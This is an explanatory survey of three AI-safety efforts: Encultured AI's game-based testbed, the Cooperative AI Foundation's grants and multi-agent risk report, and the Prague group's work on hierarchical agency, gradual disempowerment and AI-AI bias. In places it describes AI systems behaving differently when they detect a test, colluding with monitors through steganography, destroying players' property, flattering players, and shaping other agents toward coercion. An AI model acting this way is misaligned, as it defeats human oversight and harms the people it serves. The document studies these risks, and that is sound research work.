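| Agriculture | Perhaps | Rather poor | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy | Perhaps | Hard to get | Unclear | No |
| Social media | Perhaps | Yes | Not much | No |
| Education | Less easily | Yes | Not much | No |

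Better farming in one country does not usually alarm its rivals as better weapons might, but a farming tool would not attract many users or reveal much about their values. Social media and therapy did not involve physical bodies. In education, parents and governments pay while children and students do most of the learning, so a company could please its customers without serving its users. The founders also worried that one state might see another's progress in teaching software as a means of propaganda.

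Healthcare was Encultured's close second choice after games. Products such as artificial limbs would have directly involved the company with people's bodies and wellbeing. The company rated healthcare at least as high as games on everything except data, which privacy rules made hard to get. Games could attract many people and simulate physical bodies. Critch and Hay also expected the market to push a game company toward giving people good experiences, because players pay only for what they find fun.

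### How players would test an AI

The third post announced the game and described the test. Encultured AI wanted the game to be a world where many people were having fun in different ways and where researchers could introduce an experimental AI. The AI might wreck things in the game or change the players' culture in subtle ways that they disliked. If the AI spoiled the fun for everyone, the company would conclude that the AI probably should not operate on its own in the real world either.

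In a hypothetical village built by players, people trade goods and teach newcomers. Researchers add an AI and tell it to help with construction. One AI pulls down houses whose owners are away and uses the timber to build new ones. When the owners come back and complain, the researchers learn that the AI does not respect property. Another AI damages nothing but finishes every job so quickly that the players no longer need one another. They stop trading and teaching, and over the next month many of them stop logging in.

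A benchmark that counted finished houses would give both AIs a high score. The players' reactions could reveal both failures, but the second would take weeks to appear. Researchers would also need to compare the village with a similar one without the AI, because players quit games for many other reasons. The announcement did not say how the company would measure fun or make such comparisons.

The company proposed that if an AI system spoiled the game, that would be a reason not to deploy it. This is much easier to defend than treating a game that went well as proof that the system is safe. If the game became popular, the company hoped to challenge the leading AI laboratories to have their systems play "in a way that humans end up endorsing". That is a higher standard than fun, since people can enjoy something and later regret it.

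Critch and Hay also set rules for the game. It would always remain open to experiments. If players demanded violence, the company might allow some, but would also reward them for finding ways to avoid it. The company would not create characters that could suffer, and it would guard against an AI improving itself inside the game and escaping onto the internet, although the founders considered both dangers very unlikely with 2022 technology. They did not expect their company to make the world safe by itself and did not want that much power. They wanted people to learn about living with AI where mistakes would do little harm, which suited Critch's wider concern with the ways many AI systems and people might interact.

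### What had to go right

The plan depended on the game attracting players, since it could not test anything without them. One reader asked why the company was building a new game when it could put an AI into Minecraft or Terraria, popular building games that are easy to modify. A new game could fail even if the AI worked well. Another reader suggested a text-based game, because open-source code for one already existed and language models could play it immediately.

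A third reader suggested building AI characters for established studios in return for permission to run experiments. This reader had been in several amateur teams that failed to finish a game, and had noticed that the company was not advertising for a game designer. The reader estimated about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year.

Others pointed out that the team included Brandon Reinhart, a professional game developer since 1998. Reinhart had worked on Unreal Tournament at Epic Games and spent 12 years at Valve, where he helped develop Team Fortress 2 and Dota 2. A designer of partly cooperative games was still doubtful, arguing that someone who has worked mostly in established genres can badly underestimate how much thought a new kind of game needs, because nobody yet knows what will make it challenging and appealing.

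The company had a reason to build a new game: it wanted to test physical care for soft-bodied creatures, for which a world made of blocks is poorly suited. It had decided to begin with a physics engine, the software that simulates how objects move and touch. But the central test, whether an AI spoils people's fun, did not need soft bodies. The readers who recommended starting with a modified Minecraft server had the better plan, because it could have shown fairly cheaply whether players agreed with one another enough for their judgments to serve as a measurement.

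The company also needed players' enjoyment to be a good guide to what matters for alignment. One reader asked how it would compete with other studios while optimizing for things other than what players want. Someone replied that alignment testing might lead directly to what players want. This is plausible for AI characters that already behave well, since players would enjoy being around them more. But a testing ground also has to admit systems that may behave badly, and each failure spoils the game for paying customers. A company that depended on those customers would be tempted to exclude the systems that most needed testing.

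Fun can also reward the wrong behavior. An AI that flattered players and let them win might keep them happy for a long time, and some players enjoy destroying what others have made. The founders' objection to education also applies to games, because parents pay for many of the games children play. Another reader thought the game would have to be good for the world apart from any experiments it made possible.

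Finally, an AI's behavior in the game had to predict its behavior elsewhere. One reader argued that this would fail as soon as an AI realized it was being tested in a game. Members of the public would not try to keep the secret, so any AI as capable as a person would find out. A few tightly controlled experts might keep the secret, but they would produce too little data. Another reader liked the idea of people and AI systems meeting in a game but thought it risky to evaluate a powerful new model that way. This reader would have kept new models in high-security settings and let only well-vetted ones meet the public, which would have ruled out the test described in the announcement.

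Even an AI that was not trying to deceive anyone could pass a test in the game and then behave differently outside it. The agents in CoinRun appeared to be seeking the coin until researchers moved it, and an AI could learn to please players by methods that work only inside one game. Passing would therefore have been weak evidence of safety, but a failure would still have been informative, because an AI that drives people away while they are watching it is unlikely to treat them better elsewhere.

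### The turn to healthcare

There is no sign that Encultured ever released a game or a benchmark. About two years after the announcement, a reader noticed that the company had moved into healthcare and asked Critch what had happened to the game and whether another team should take up the idea. No explanation seems to have followed.

The company presented the change on its blog as a continuation. It said it had originally aimed to learn about interaction between people and AI in ways that would help far beyond entertainment, and had come to see healthcare as "a likely next step for us after gaming". Its vision for 2027 and beyond was "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair damage to cells, organs, people and perhaps even groups of people. The company thought the theory needed to heal conflicts inside a body, such as autoimmune disease, might resemble the theory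 needed to heal conflicts in society. It had introduced this idea of health at many scales in its first post in 2022.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) explains why he moved from mathematical research to game environments that included caretaking relationships, and then to healthcare in the real economy. He feared that AI might take over one industry after another until the economy no longer needed people, even if every system obeyed its owner. He therefore wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, because companies in those industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well. He also thought that people worried about AI had put too much effort into government and technical work and too little into business.

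These reasons explain why Critch wanted to run a company, but not why he gave up on games, since his list of industries that serve people includes entertainment. He called healthcare his favorite and found health an inspiring concept because healthy cells, families and countries all have flexible but functional boundaries. He also expected helping patients to be rewarding even if the larger plan failed. None of this shows whether the game ran into technical trouble, lacked money or came to seem less important.

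One reader of the essay bet that the plan would prove flawed once someone worked it out in detail. Another asked how people could keep the rules in their favor without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that people must keep some of that power to survive, and that they still have some influence over healthcare because they are its final customers. His argument is for protecting a whole industry, and it leaves open how much one small company can contribute.

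A patient could hire the company to collect their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff did this with AI tools they built as they went along. They did not train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients could have their data deleted afterward.

That policy avoided much of the privacy problem that had ruled out healthcare in 2022, but it also meant giving up much of what the founders had wanted from a service. They had originally wanted customers partly so that researchers could experiment with AI among them and learn from the data. The healthcare business was mainly meant to help its customers.

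Encultured now does business mainly as HealthcareAgents. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* also lists BayesMed and several less common names the company was testing in advertisements, such as CureWith and HealWith. Through the form, the company offers help to patients and support to clinicians, mostly in the United States. The form also shows that the parent company is still a public benefit corporation. In a job application form for a business development manager, HealthcareAgents called itself "still a small start-up" and gave Berkeley as its main office.

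The only available figure for Encultured's funding comes from a startup database. VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023) lists a total of $4.1 million by March 2023. It labels the latest round a Series A, the usual name for a startup's first large investment from venture capital firms, but does not name the investors. If the figure is right, Encultured had more than five times the $730,000 that Aligned AI reported raising later that year, and enough to pay its team, estimated at about three people in 2022, for several years. In that case, it probably did not abandon the game because of an early shortage of money.

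By spring 2026 Critch was also running theMultiplicity.ai, which he lists together with Encultured and HealthcareAgents as a single full-time job. A user asks one question and receives answers from the models of several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to its entry in the software directory G2, the service summarizes where the models agree and disagree, and can have them rank options or estimate quantities. Paid plans start at $5 a month. The service does not test how an AI affects a community that has to live with it.

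## The Cooperative AI Foundation: teaching AI systems to find common ground

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI. It is mainly interested in what happens when several AI systems act for people who want different things. It wants such systems to have cooperative intelligence, meaning the ability to find and keep arrangements that benefit themselves and others.

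### Why winning games was not enough

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the case for the field before the foundation existed. It noted that AI's most famous victories over other players had come in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. In these zero-sum games, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Researchers had a good reason to start with them, because a two-player zero-sum game has a best strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. But neither player can gain by helping the other, so an AI trained on such games never has to strike a bargain, keep a promise or decide whom to trust.

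In most situations, people's interests partly agree and partly conflict. To show how rare pure conflict is, Dafoe and colleagues considered games in which two players each have two choices. There are 144 such games if only the order in which each player ranks the outcomes matters, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually creates another chance to cooperate, if only because two players can join forces against the third.

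The team also compared which kinds of games researchers cited. In machine-learning papers, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. These are rough figures based on keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". The count of possible games is also limited evidence, since some of the 144 may be far more common in life than others. Neither number affects the central point that an AI's record in games where cooperation is impossible is weak evidence of how well it cooperates. Some methods do carry over, and researchers have used a technique from poker to improve results in mixed-motive games.

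In May 2021 Allan Dafoe, the lead author, and five colleagues took the argument to a wider audience in the journal *Nature*. In their commentary, excerpted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they described self-driving cars as novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians, and blamed a research tradition that studies agents in isolation. In a passage quoted by the University of Waterloo, they called for more work on norms and on tools that help people cooperate, and for AI researchers to learn from fields such as psychology, law and anthropology.

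The founders distinguished this work from most alignment research. Dafoe and colleagues call getting an AI to adopt the goals of the person it serves a "vertical" problem, and getting people with different goals, or their AIs, to cooperate a "horizontal" one. An AI bargaining for a buyer and another bargaining for a seller can both be perfectly aligned and still fail to reach a deal that would have suited everyone.

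### What cooperative intelligence consists of

Dafoe and colleagues divide the requirements for cooperation into four parts and illustrate each with self-driving cars.

- Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, often from their beliefs and goals. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication is the ability to exchange information. A car waiting for a parking space may need to show the drivers behind it why it has stopped. Communication becomes harder when interests conflict, because each side then has a reason to mislead the other.
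- Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat that others can believe. A driver may open a gap for a car that has to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving and not settle in the gap.
- Institutions are the rules and structures that support cooperation. They range from the custom of driving on one side of the road to congestion charges and courts.

Institutions belong to groups, so a single AI cannot learn to have them. It can learn to follow them, and AI tools may help people design better ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation says researchers have not yet fully defined the skills of cooperative intelligence, which makes progress hard to measure.

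### A game that capable agents lose

Suppose two delivery companies each use an AI agent to plan routes, and each agent must decide whether to share its traffic reports. Sharing lowers its own company's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other company's by 1.5. These changes produce the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and shared interests.

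| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 1.5 |
| A withholds | A gets 1.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 1.5 by withholding and 1 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 0.5 by sharing. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would get 1 if both shared. Greater intelligence does not help, because neither agent has made a mistake. Talking does not help either, because an agent that has promised to share still gains by withholding.

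A believable commitment changes the result. Suppose A can bind itself to share if and only if B does, perhaps through a neutral server that releases the reports only once it has both sets. B can then no longer get A's reports while withholding its own. It gets 1 if it shares and 0 if it withholds, so it shares. This works only if B can check that A is bound.

Repeated dealings can have the same effect. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat, sharing in the first round and then copying whatever B did in the previous one. If B withholds once and then goes back to sharing, it gains 0.5 immediately but loses 1.5 in the next round, when A withholds in return. Withholding therefore gives B no advantage on average if the chance of another round is at least one in three.

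This solution can fail if the agents know exactly when their dealings will end. Neither has a reason to share in the last round, so neither can expect a reward for sharing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that don't reason as far ahead may keep cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly. More capable AI systems could therefore cooperate less than people do, unless they have ways to make commitments.

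### The same skills can serve threats and collusion

Commitment is less benign in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who can credibly commit to going straight forces the other to swerve and gains at the other's expense, but if both commit, they crash.

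Cooperation can also harm people who aren't part of it. Two sellers' agents could use tit-for-tat to keep prices high, each cutting its price only if the other does, and their customers would pay more. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* discusses these dangers in a section on exclusion, collusion and coercion.

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that understanding others can help an agent deceive them, and that an agent that can commit to an agreement may also be able to commit to a threat. It therefore aims for "differential progress" and wants to fund research that does more to advance skills that raise welfare across many settings than skills that are equally useful for harm.

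This is a sensible aim, but it is easier to apply to particular mechanisms than to general abilities. A server that releases two sets of reports at the same time cannot carry out a threat, although two sellers could use it to exchange pricing plans. An AI that can bind itself to any promise can also use that ability to make binding threats. One of the foundation's early grants, £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London, was for "opponent shaping", in which an agent acts to influence what other agents learn. Khan's project aimed to steer those agents toward better outcomes for everyone, but an agent might also use the same skill to teach others to give in to it.

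### A charity with $15 million before it existed

When the *Nature* commentary appeared on 4 May 2021, the foundation did not yet legally exist, but the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, had already committed $15 million to it. The foundation then described itself as a "forthcoming" charity and listed its prospective trustees as Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, and Ruairi Donnelly. Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield had helped write the commentary. The charity regulator did not register the foundation until December 2022.

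This was an unusual position for a new alignment group. Aligned AI had to persuade investors and customers to pay for its idea, while the foundation had to find good researchers to fund. The foundation also had well-known trustees from the start, which probably helped it interest academics who would have ignored an unknown charity.

The charity has received the gift in installments, although its website and the EA Forum both call it an endowment, which is usually a large sum that a charity invests so it can spend the returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records an installment of £1.95 million that year, part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. The charity kept its reserves in cash and made no investments. The next installment, for 2024, was $3.0 million. A four-year commitment covering both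 years should end by 2026, and it is unclear whether the funder has renewed it.

### Grants, contests and courses

At the start, the foundation announced a $500,000 grant to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. It also reported that its funder would give the lab another $3 million directly. The lab studies what game theory should look like when the players are advanced AI agents, which differ from people in ways that affect cooperation. For example, one agent may be able to read another's code before deciding whether to cooperate with it.

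The other grant, of $200,000, supported Christian Schroeder de Witt's work at the University of Oxford. He joined a new group led by Jakob Foerster, which studies agents that learn while the agents around them are also learning. This is harder than learning in a fixed world, because a strategy that works can fail once the other agents adapt to it.

Grantmaking grew quickly in 2023, when the foundation committed £1.81 million to eight universities and one individual. Many of these projects dealt with how to recognize cooperation. The foundation says that people in a $500,000 project at Stanford judge whether one simulated agent helped or hindered another, and that a $450,000 project at the University of Washington and Berkeley tests how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about others. In 2024 the foundation added $347,424 for researchers at the University of Michigan to develop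 standard measures of cooperation, based on the results agents achieve as well as how much they care about others.

The foundation then had trouble finding suitable projects to support, though it was not short of money. It had more than £2 million in reserve at the start of 2024 and expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research that year if it received enough good proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records about 350 applications. The foundation funded three, for a total of £657,000, and two more were awaiting revisions. It responded by describing what it wanted more precisely, asking only the best applicants for full proposals, and adding a program for early-career researchers.

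It also tried to attract researchers through contests at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. The 2023 contest used Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds that tests how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. It had a $10,000 prize pool and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. In 2024 the foundation switched to language models with Concordia, software that creates text-based worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games. That contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, but only 15 beat the strongest agent the organizers had provided for comparison.

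For newcomers, the foundation runs a summer school, which had about 50 students in 2023 and 46 in 2024. It launched an online curriculum in 2024. It has also launched a fellowship for doctoral students, which attracted 150 applications for 16 places, half of them fully funded. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) reports that 74% of the 2024 summer school students felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field. Cecilia Tilli, who oversees the foundation's grants, wrote that it was still too early to judge the long-term effect of its work. Motivation just after a summer school is weak evidence of a later career, and the number of contest entries measures interest rather than improvements in AI.

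### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the foundation's most ambitious publication, came out in February 2025. It classifies the ways groups of AI agents can cause harm that would be absent, or much easier to prevent, with a single agent. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led a team of 44 authors from universities, AI companies and nonprofits, including Apart Research.

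They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents want and what people want from them. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, as when two cars try to avoid a collision and both turn the same way. In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate, as in the game with the traffic reports. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

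Collusion could also undermine efforts to make AI safe. Some proposals use one AI to monitor another, and they fail if the monitor helps the system it is supposed to watch. Agents might collude without people noticing by using steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Teaching AI systems to cooperate better could make this problem worse, so the foundation's aim has to include controlling when they cooperate.

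Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they deceive one another or miss a deal that would suit both |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections greatly changes how the whole group behaves |
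| Selection pressures | Training and competition favor agents with undesirable traits, such as aggression |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another and produce feedback loops that nobody can predict |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they use commitments to make threats |
| Emergent agency | A group of harmless systems develops goals or abilities that no member has alone |
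| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or a breach spreads from one agent to others |

The report says that the factors overlap and may not be complete. The classification is useful mainly as a checklist for developers, who usually test each system alone. It doesn't show them which risks deserve the most effort, because the report acknowledges that researchers still need better methods for estimating how likely and how severe these failures are. Groups of advanced agents were also rare when the report came out, so much of its evidence came from experiments, simpler algorithms and comparisons with markets.

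The report had some influence before publication. In 2024 the foundation presented a short version to the officials and experts drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and joined the working groups on identifying and reducing risks. The foundation says later drafts included most of the multi-agent risks it had proposed. This is a more concrete result than any its surveys show, although companies that follow the code may still give little attention to a risk it lists.

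### Money, staff and work in 2026

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows that the foundation was slow to start spending its money. The staff numbers come from the charity register, and the reserves figures come from the foundation's accounts.

| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves at year end | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | £2.46 million | 3 |
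| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £2.08 million | 5 |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £2.72 million | 6 |

At the 2024 rate of spending, the reserves would have lasted about 19 months without new income. By spring 2026 the foundation listed 11 team members, so its costs had probably risen.

The board had also changed. Amodei resigned in March 2025, and Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair that May. Donnelly left in June, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaker at the foundation's main funder, Macroscopic Ventures, joined the same day. The other new trustees were Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, who had co-written both of the field's founding papers.

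In spring 2026 the foundation advertised for its first chief executive. Its advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, explains that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected, and that even the foundation's basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. The new chief executive would also have to find a wider range of funders. The foundation chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) gives October 2026 as the starting date.

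By then, other funders had taken up the subject. In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Google's charitable arm also supported the fund, which was more than three times the foundation's 2024 income. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million for realistic testbeds such as virtual marketplaces, studies of how networks of agents fail, secure systems for identity and commitment, and ways to monitor large populations of agents.

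The fund is good evidence that the founders chose a subject that would matter. It also makes the foundation's own criterion of neglectedness harder to meet, since a company such as Google DeepMind now has commercial reasons to pay for some of this research. The partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems, and they designed the fund for those that companies would otherwise not work on.

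## The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague: agents made of other agents

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started the Alignment of Complex Systems group, a small research team at Charles University in Prague, in 2022. The group studies how separate agents deal with one another, which is the Cooperative AI Foundation's main interest. It also studies agents made up of other agents, such as a company and its staff, because it expects advanced AI to operate inside organizations, markets and states.

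Kulveit has a doctorate in physics from Charles University and, like Armstrong, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to the MATS page *Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit also modeled the Covid-19 pandemic and advised several governments and the World Health Organization. The group belongs to Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute whose experts range from statistical physicists to anthropologists.

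### Many alignment problems at once

In its founding announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group described an alignment problem at every boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, the developers and their government, or two governments. Researchers usually study one boundary and assume that the others can be treated separately, but the founders thought that the problems would often affect one another. For example, a very persuasive AI could do exactly what its owner wants and still disrupt a country's politics.

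One commenter objected that the boundary between developers and their AI is far harder and more lethal than all the others, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for it. Kulveit later gave a partial answer in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). He expected many people and AI systems to hold some power. He did not think the world was heading where many alignment researchers had assumed, toward a first very powerful AI strong enough to settle everyone else's conflicts. This disagreement divided many of the new groups.

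### What a theory of composite agents would have to explain

The group uses the term "hierarchical agency" for cases where both a whole and its parts behave like agents. Kulveit uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which counts something as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires helps predict its behavior. A corporation usually passes, and so do its employees. A crowd in a shopping mall does not, although each person in it does.

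Suppose a software company aims to grow as fast as possible, while most of its engineers want interesting work and free evenings. The engineers can force the company to accept slower growth by arguing, refusing overtime or leaving. The company also influences the engineers, since it decides whom to hire and promote. If it always favors people who care most about growth, a staff survey ten years later may show that nearly everyone shares its goal. Someone who only added up the employees' preferences would miss that the company had produced this agreement by changing its staff.

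Existing mathematics covers parts of this example. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, describes the engineers' influence on the company. Kulveit told Filan that it cannot easily express what it means for a company to want more loyal employees. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions, but they allow few kinds of interaction besides trading. The group wanted a "vertical game theory" that would describe how a whole and its parts cooperate, threaten or exploit each other. (Dafoe and colleagues use "vertical" differently, for the relation between an AI and the person it serves.)

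*Hierarchical Agency*, which Kulveit published in November 2024, gives three requirements for such a theory.

- It must use the same type of mathematical object at every level. A method that starts with agents and combines them into a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent and cannot become part of a larger one.
- Its objects must have something like goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, such as the company's wish for loyalty.
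- It must be rich enough for real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains power over its own parts.

Kulveit most hoped for a theory precise enough to define kindness between a whole and its parts. For example, it would distinguish a company that persuades its engineers fairly from one that wears them down.

The same problem arises inside one person. The group's founding announcement models a person as several parts that share a picture of the world but want different things, with a process such as voting that combines those wants into a decision. An AI serving a smoker who wants to quit could buy the cigarettes, hide them, or try to make the smoker want only one thing. Each could count as alignment with that person. The founders worried that an apparently successful AI would choose the third option and pressure its users to change, because consistent people are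 easier to serve.

A reader of Kulveit's 2024 essay asked whether only the top-level agent's alignment mattered. Kulveit replied that the top level need not be the most powerful, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has far less power than its members. The reader also pointed out that economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining many tools rather than relying on one mathematical theory. Kulveit thought AI was different because people may need to specify how an AI's values should change, and a mathematical specification would be more likely to hold up as the AI became more intelligent.

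That is a good reason to want a theory, but weak evidence that one can be found. Kulveit compared the field to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moral philosophers all had informal ideas about similar problems. He told Filan that it took some of the best mathematicians of the twentieth century to invent game theory. The Prague group had only a few researchers. In May 2024 Kulveit called the project "a bit of a moonshot" and said that the group had not succeeded yet. By November, several attempts at an introduction were still drafts, so he explained the idea in an edited conversation with the language model Claude. The conversation describes what the theory should do, but contains no mathematics.

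### Language models as predicting minds

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors in those predictions. It can do this by correcting its beliefs or by acting to make a prediction come true, as when a person who expects to be holding a cup of tea reaches for one.

Kulveit saw the theory as a promising basis for hierarchical agency because it describes both goals and perceptions as beliefs, which could give a whole and its parts the same mathematical form. Many neuroscientists accept that the brain predicts its sensory inputs, but Kulveit acknowledged that extending this idea to action is more controversial and that the mathematics is unfinished.

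The group's December 2023 paper *Predictive Minds* applied the theory to language models, which also learn by predicting their input, in this case text. A model's answers affect the world when people act on them or post them online, but the model may never learn from those effects, whereas a person who moves a hand sees the result at once. If later models train on text about earlier ones, there is feedback, but it is slow. The paper considered what would happen if this feedback became faster.

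The group also ran experiments in which language models negotiated for people, for example over the sale of a car. A model trained to be helpful is weak in this role because it may obey if the seller's AI tells it that it must accept an amazing deal. A small university team could do this work without a large laboratory's computers because it needed only ordinary paid access to the models.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

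The group's best-known work, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues in six steps that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever rebels. The argument does not depend on a finished theory. Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute was one of the six authors.

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
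2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot work without human labor and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change the law, and then use the law to become wealthier.
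6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter.

The economic part starts from consumers' share of spending in the American economy, about 70%, and the share of output that goes to pay for labor, about 60%. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would fall and businesses would have less reason to serve people. A company that kept its human staff on principle would lose to competitors that did not.

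States also depend on people, who pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their populations. In culture, harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do. AI could remove that limit. The paper's early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models through the slow loop described in *Predictive Minds*, and models from other companies now imitate it easily.

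Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state protected people from the economy, for instance by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also want limits on AI's influence, stronger human control, and research on aligning whole societies. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

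Filan had already questioned the comparison with oil states when Kulveit used it in their 2024 interview, pointing out that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has enormous mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that such countries usually had good institutions before they became rich in resources, and that the theory predicts a tendency, not a rule. That answer also weakens the warning, since today's democracies would enter an age of AI with their institutions already in place, as Norway did with oil. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, while the AI in this argument would replace them in those roles too. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can survive when a state stops needing its citizens in one way, but it doesn't show whether they could survive if the state stopped needing them altogether.

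A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious problem for the more extreme version of the argument, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and political order. If mass unemployment and unrest damaged these, progress might stall while companies and states still needed people. The assumption is less of a problem for the milder version, in which people stay prosperous but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions, because that future doesn't require such a breakdown. The milder version is also harder to recognize, and some people would not call it a catastrophe.

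Other researchers have begun to use the scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part into a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. The flowchart makes the risk easier to analyze, but it leaves out culture and therefore much of the original claim that each system makes the others worse.

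### Do language models favor text written by AI?

The group tested whether AI assistants that choose what to buy or read prefer options described by another AI, which is one way people might lose economic influence. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Three of the six authors, including Kulveit and Gavenčiak, belonged to the Prague group.

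The team collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had each model write its own versions. For products, the model received a plain list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, so it could not copy the style. For papers, it received the full text without the abstract. The team then gave each model a human description and an AI description of the same item and asked it to recommend one product, paper or film. Each model received every pair twice, once in each order.

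Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. The only AI-written texts they judged were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team measured bias as how much more often the models chose AI-described items than people did.

| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
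| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

The result for products is strong, because people clearly preferred the human-written advertisements and the models clearly did not. The other results are less certain. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version that covered only products and papers, called the evidence on papers inconclusive. In the film test, the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

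The human comparison is also small, with six judges for each kind of item. The judges could answer that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The 2024 version included the "no preference" answers in the total, which made people look less favorable to AI. Excluding them raises the share of people choosing GPT-3.5's product descriptions in that version from 29% to 34%, far too little to close the gap with the models.

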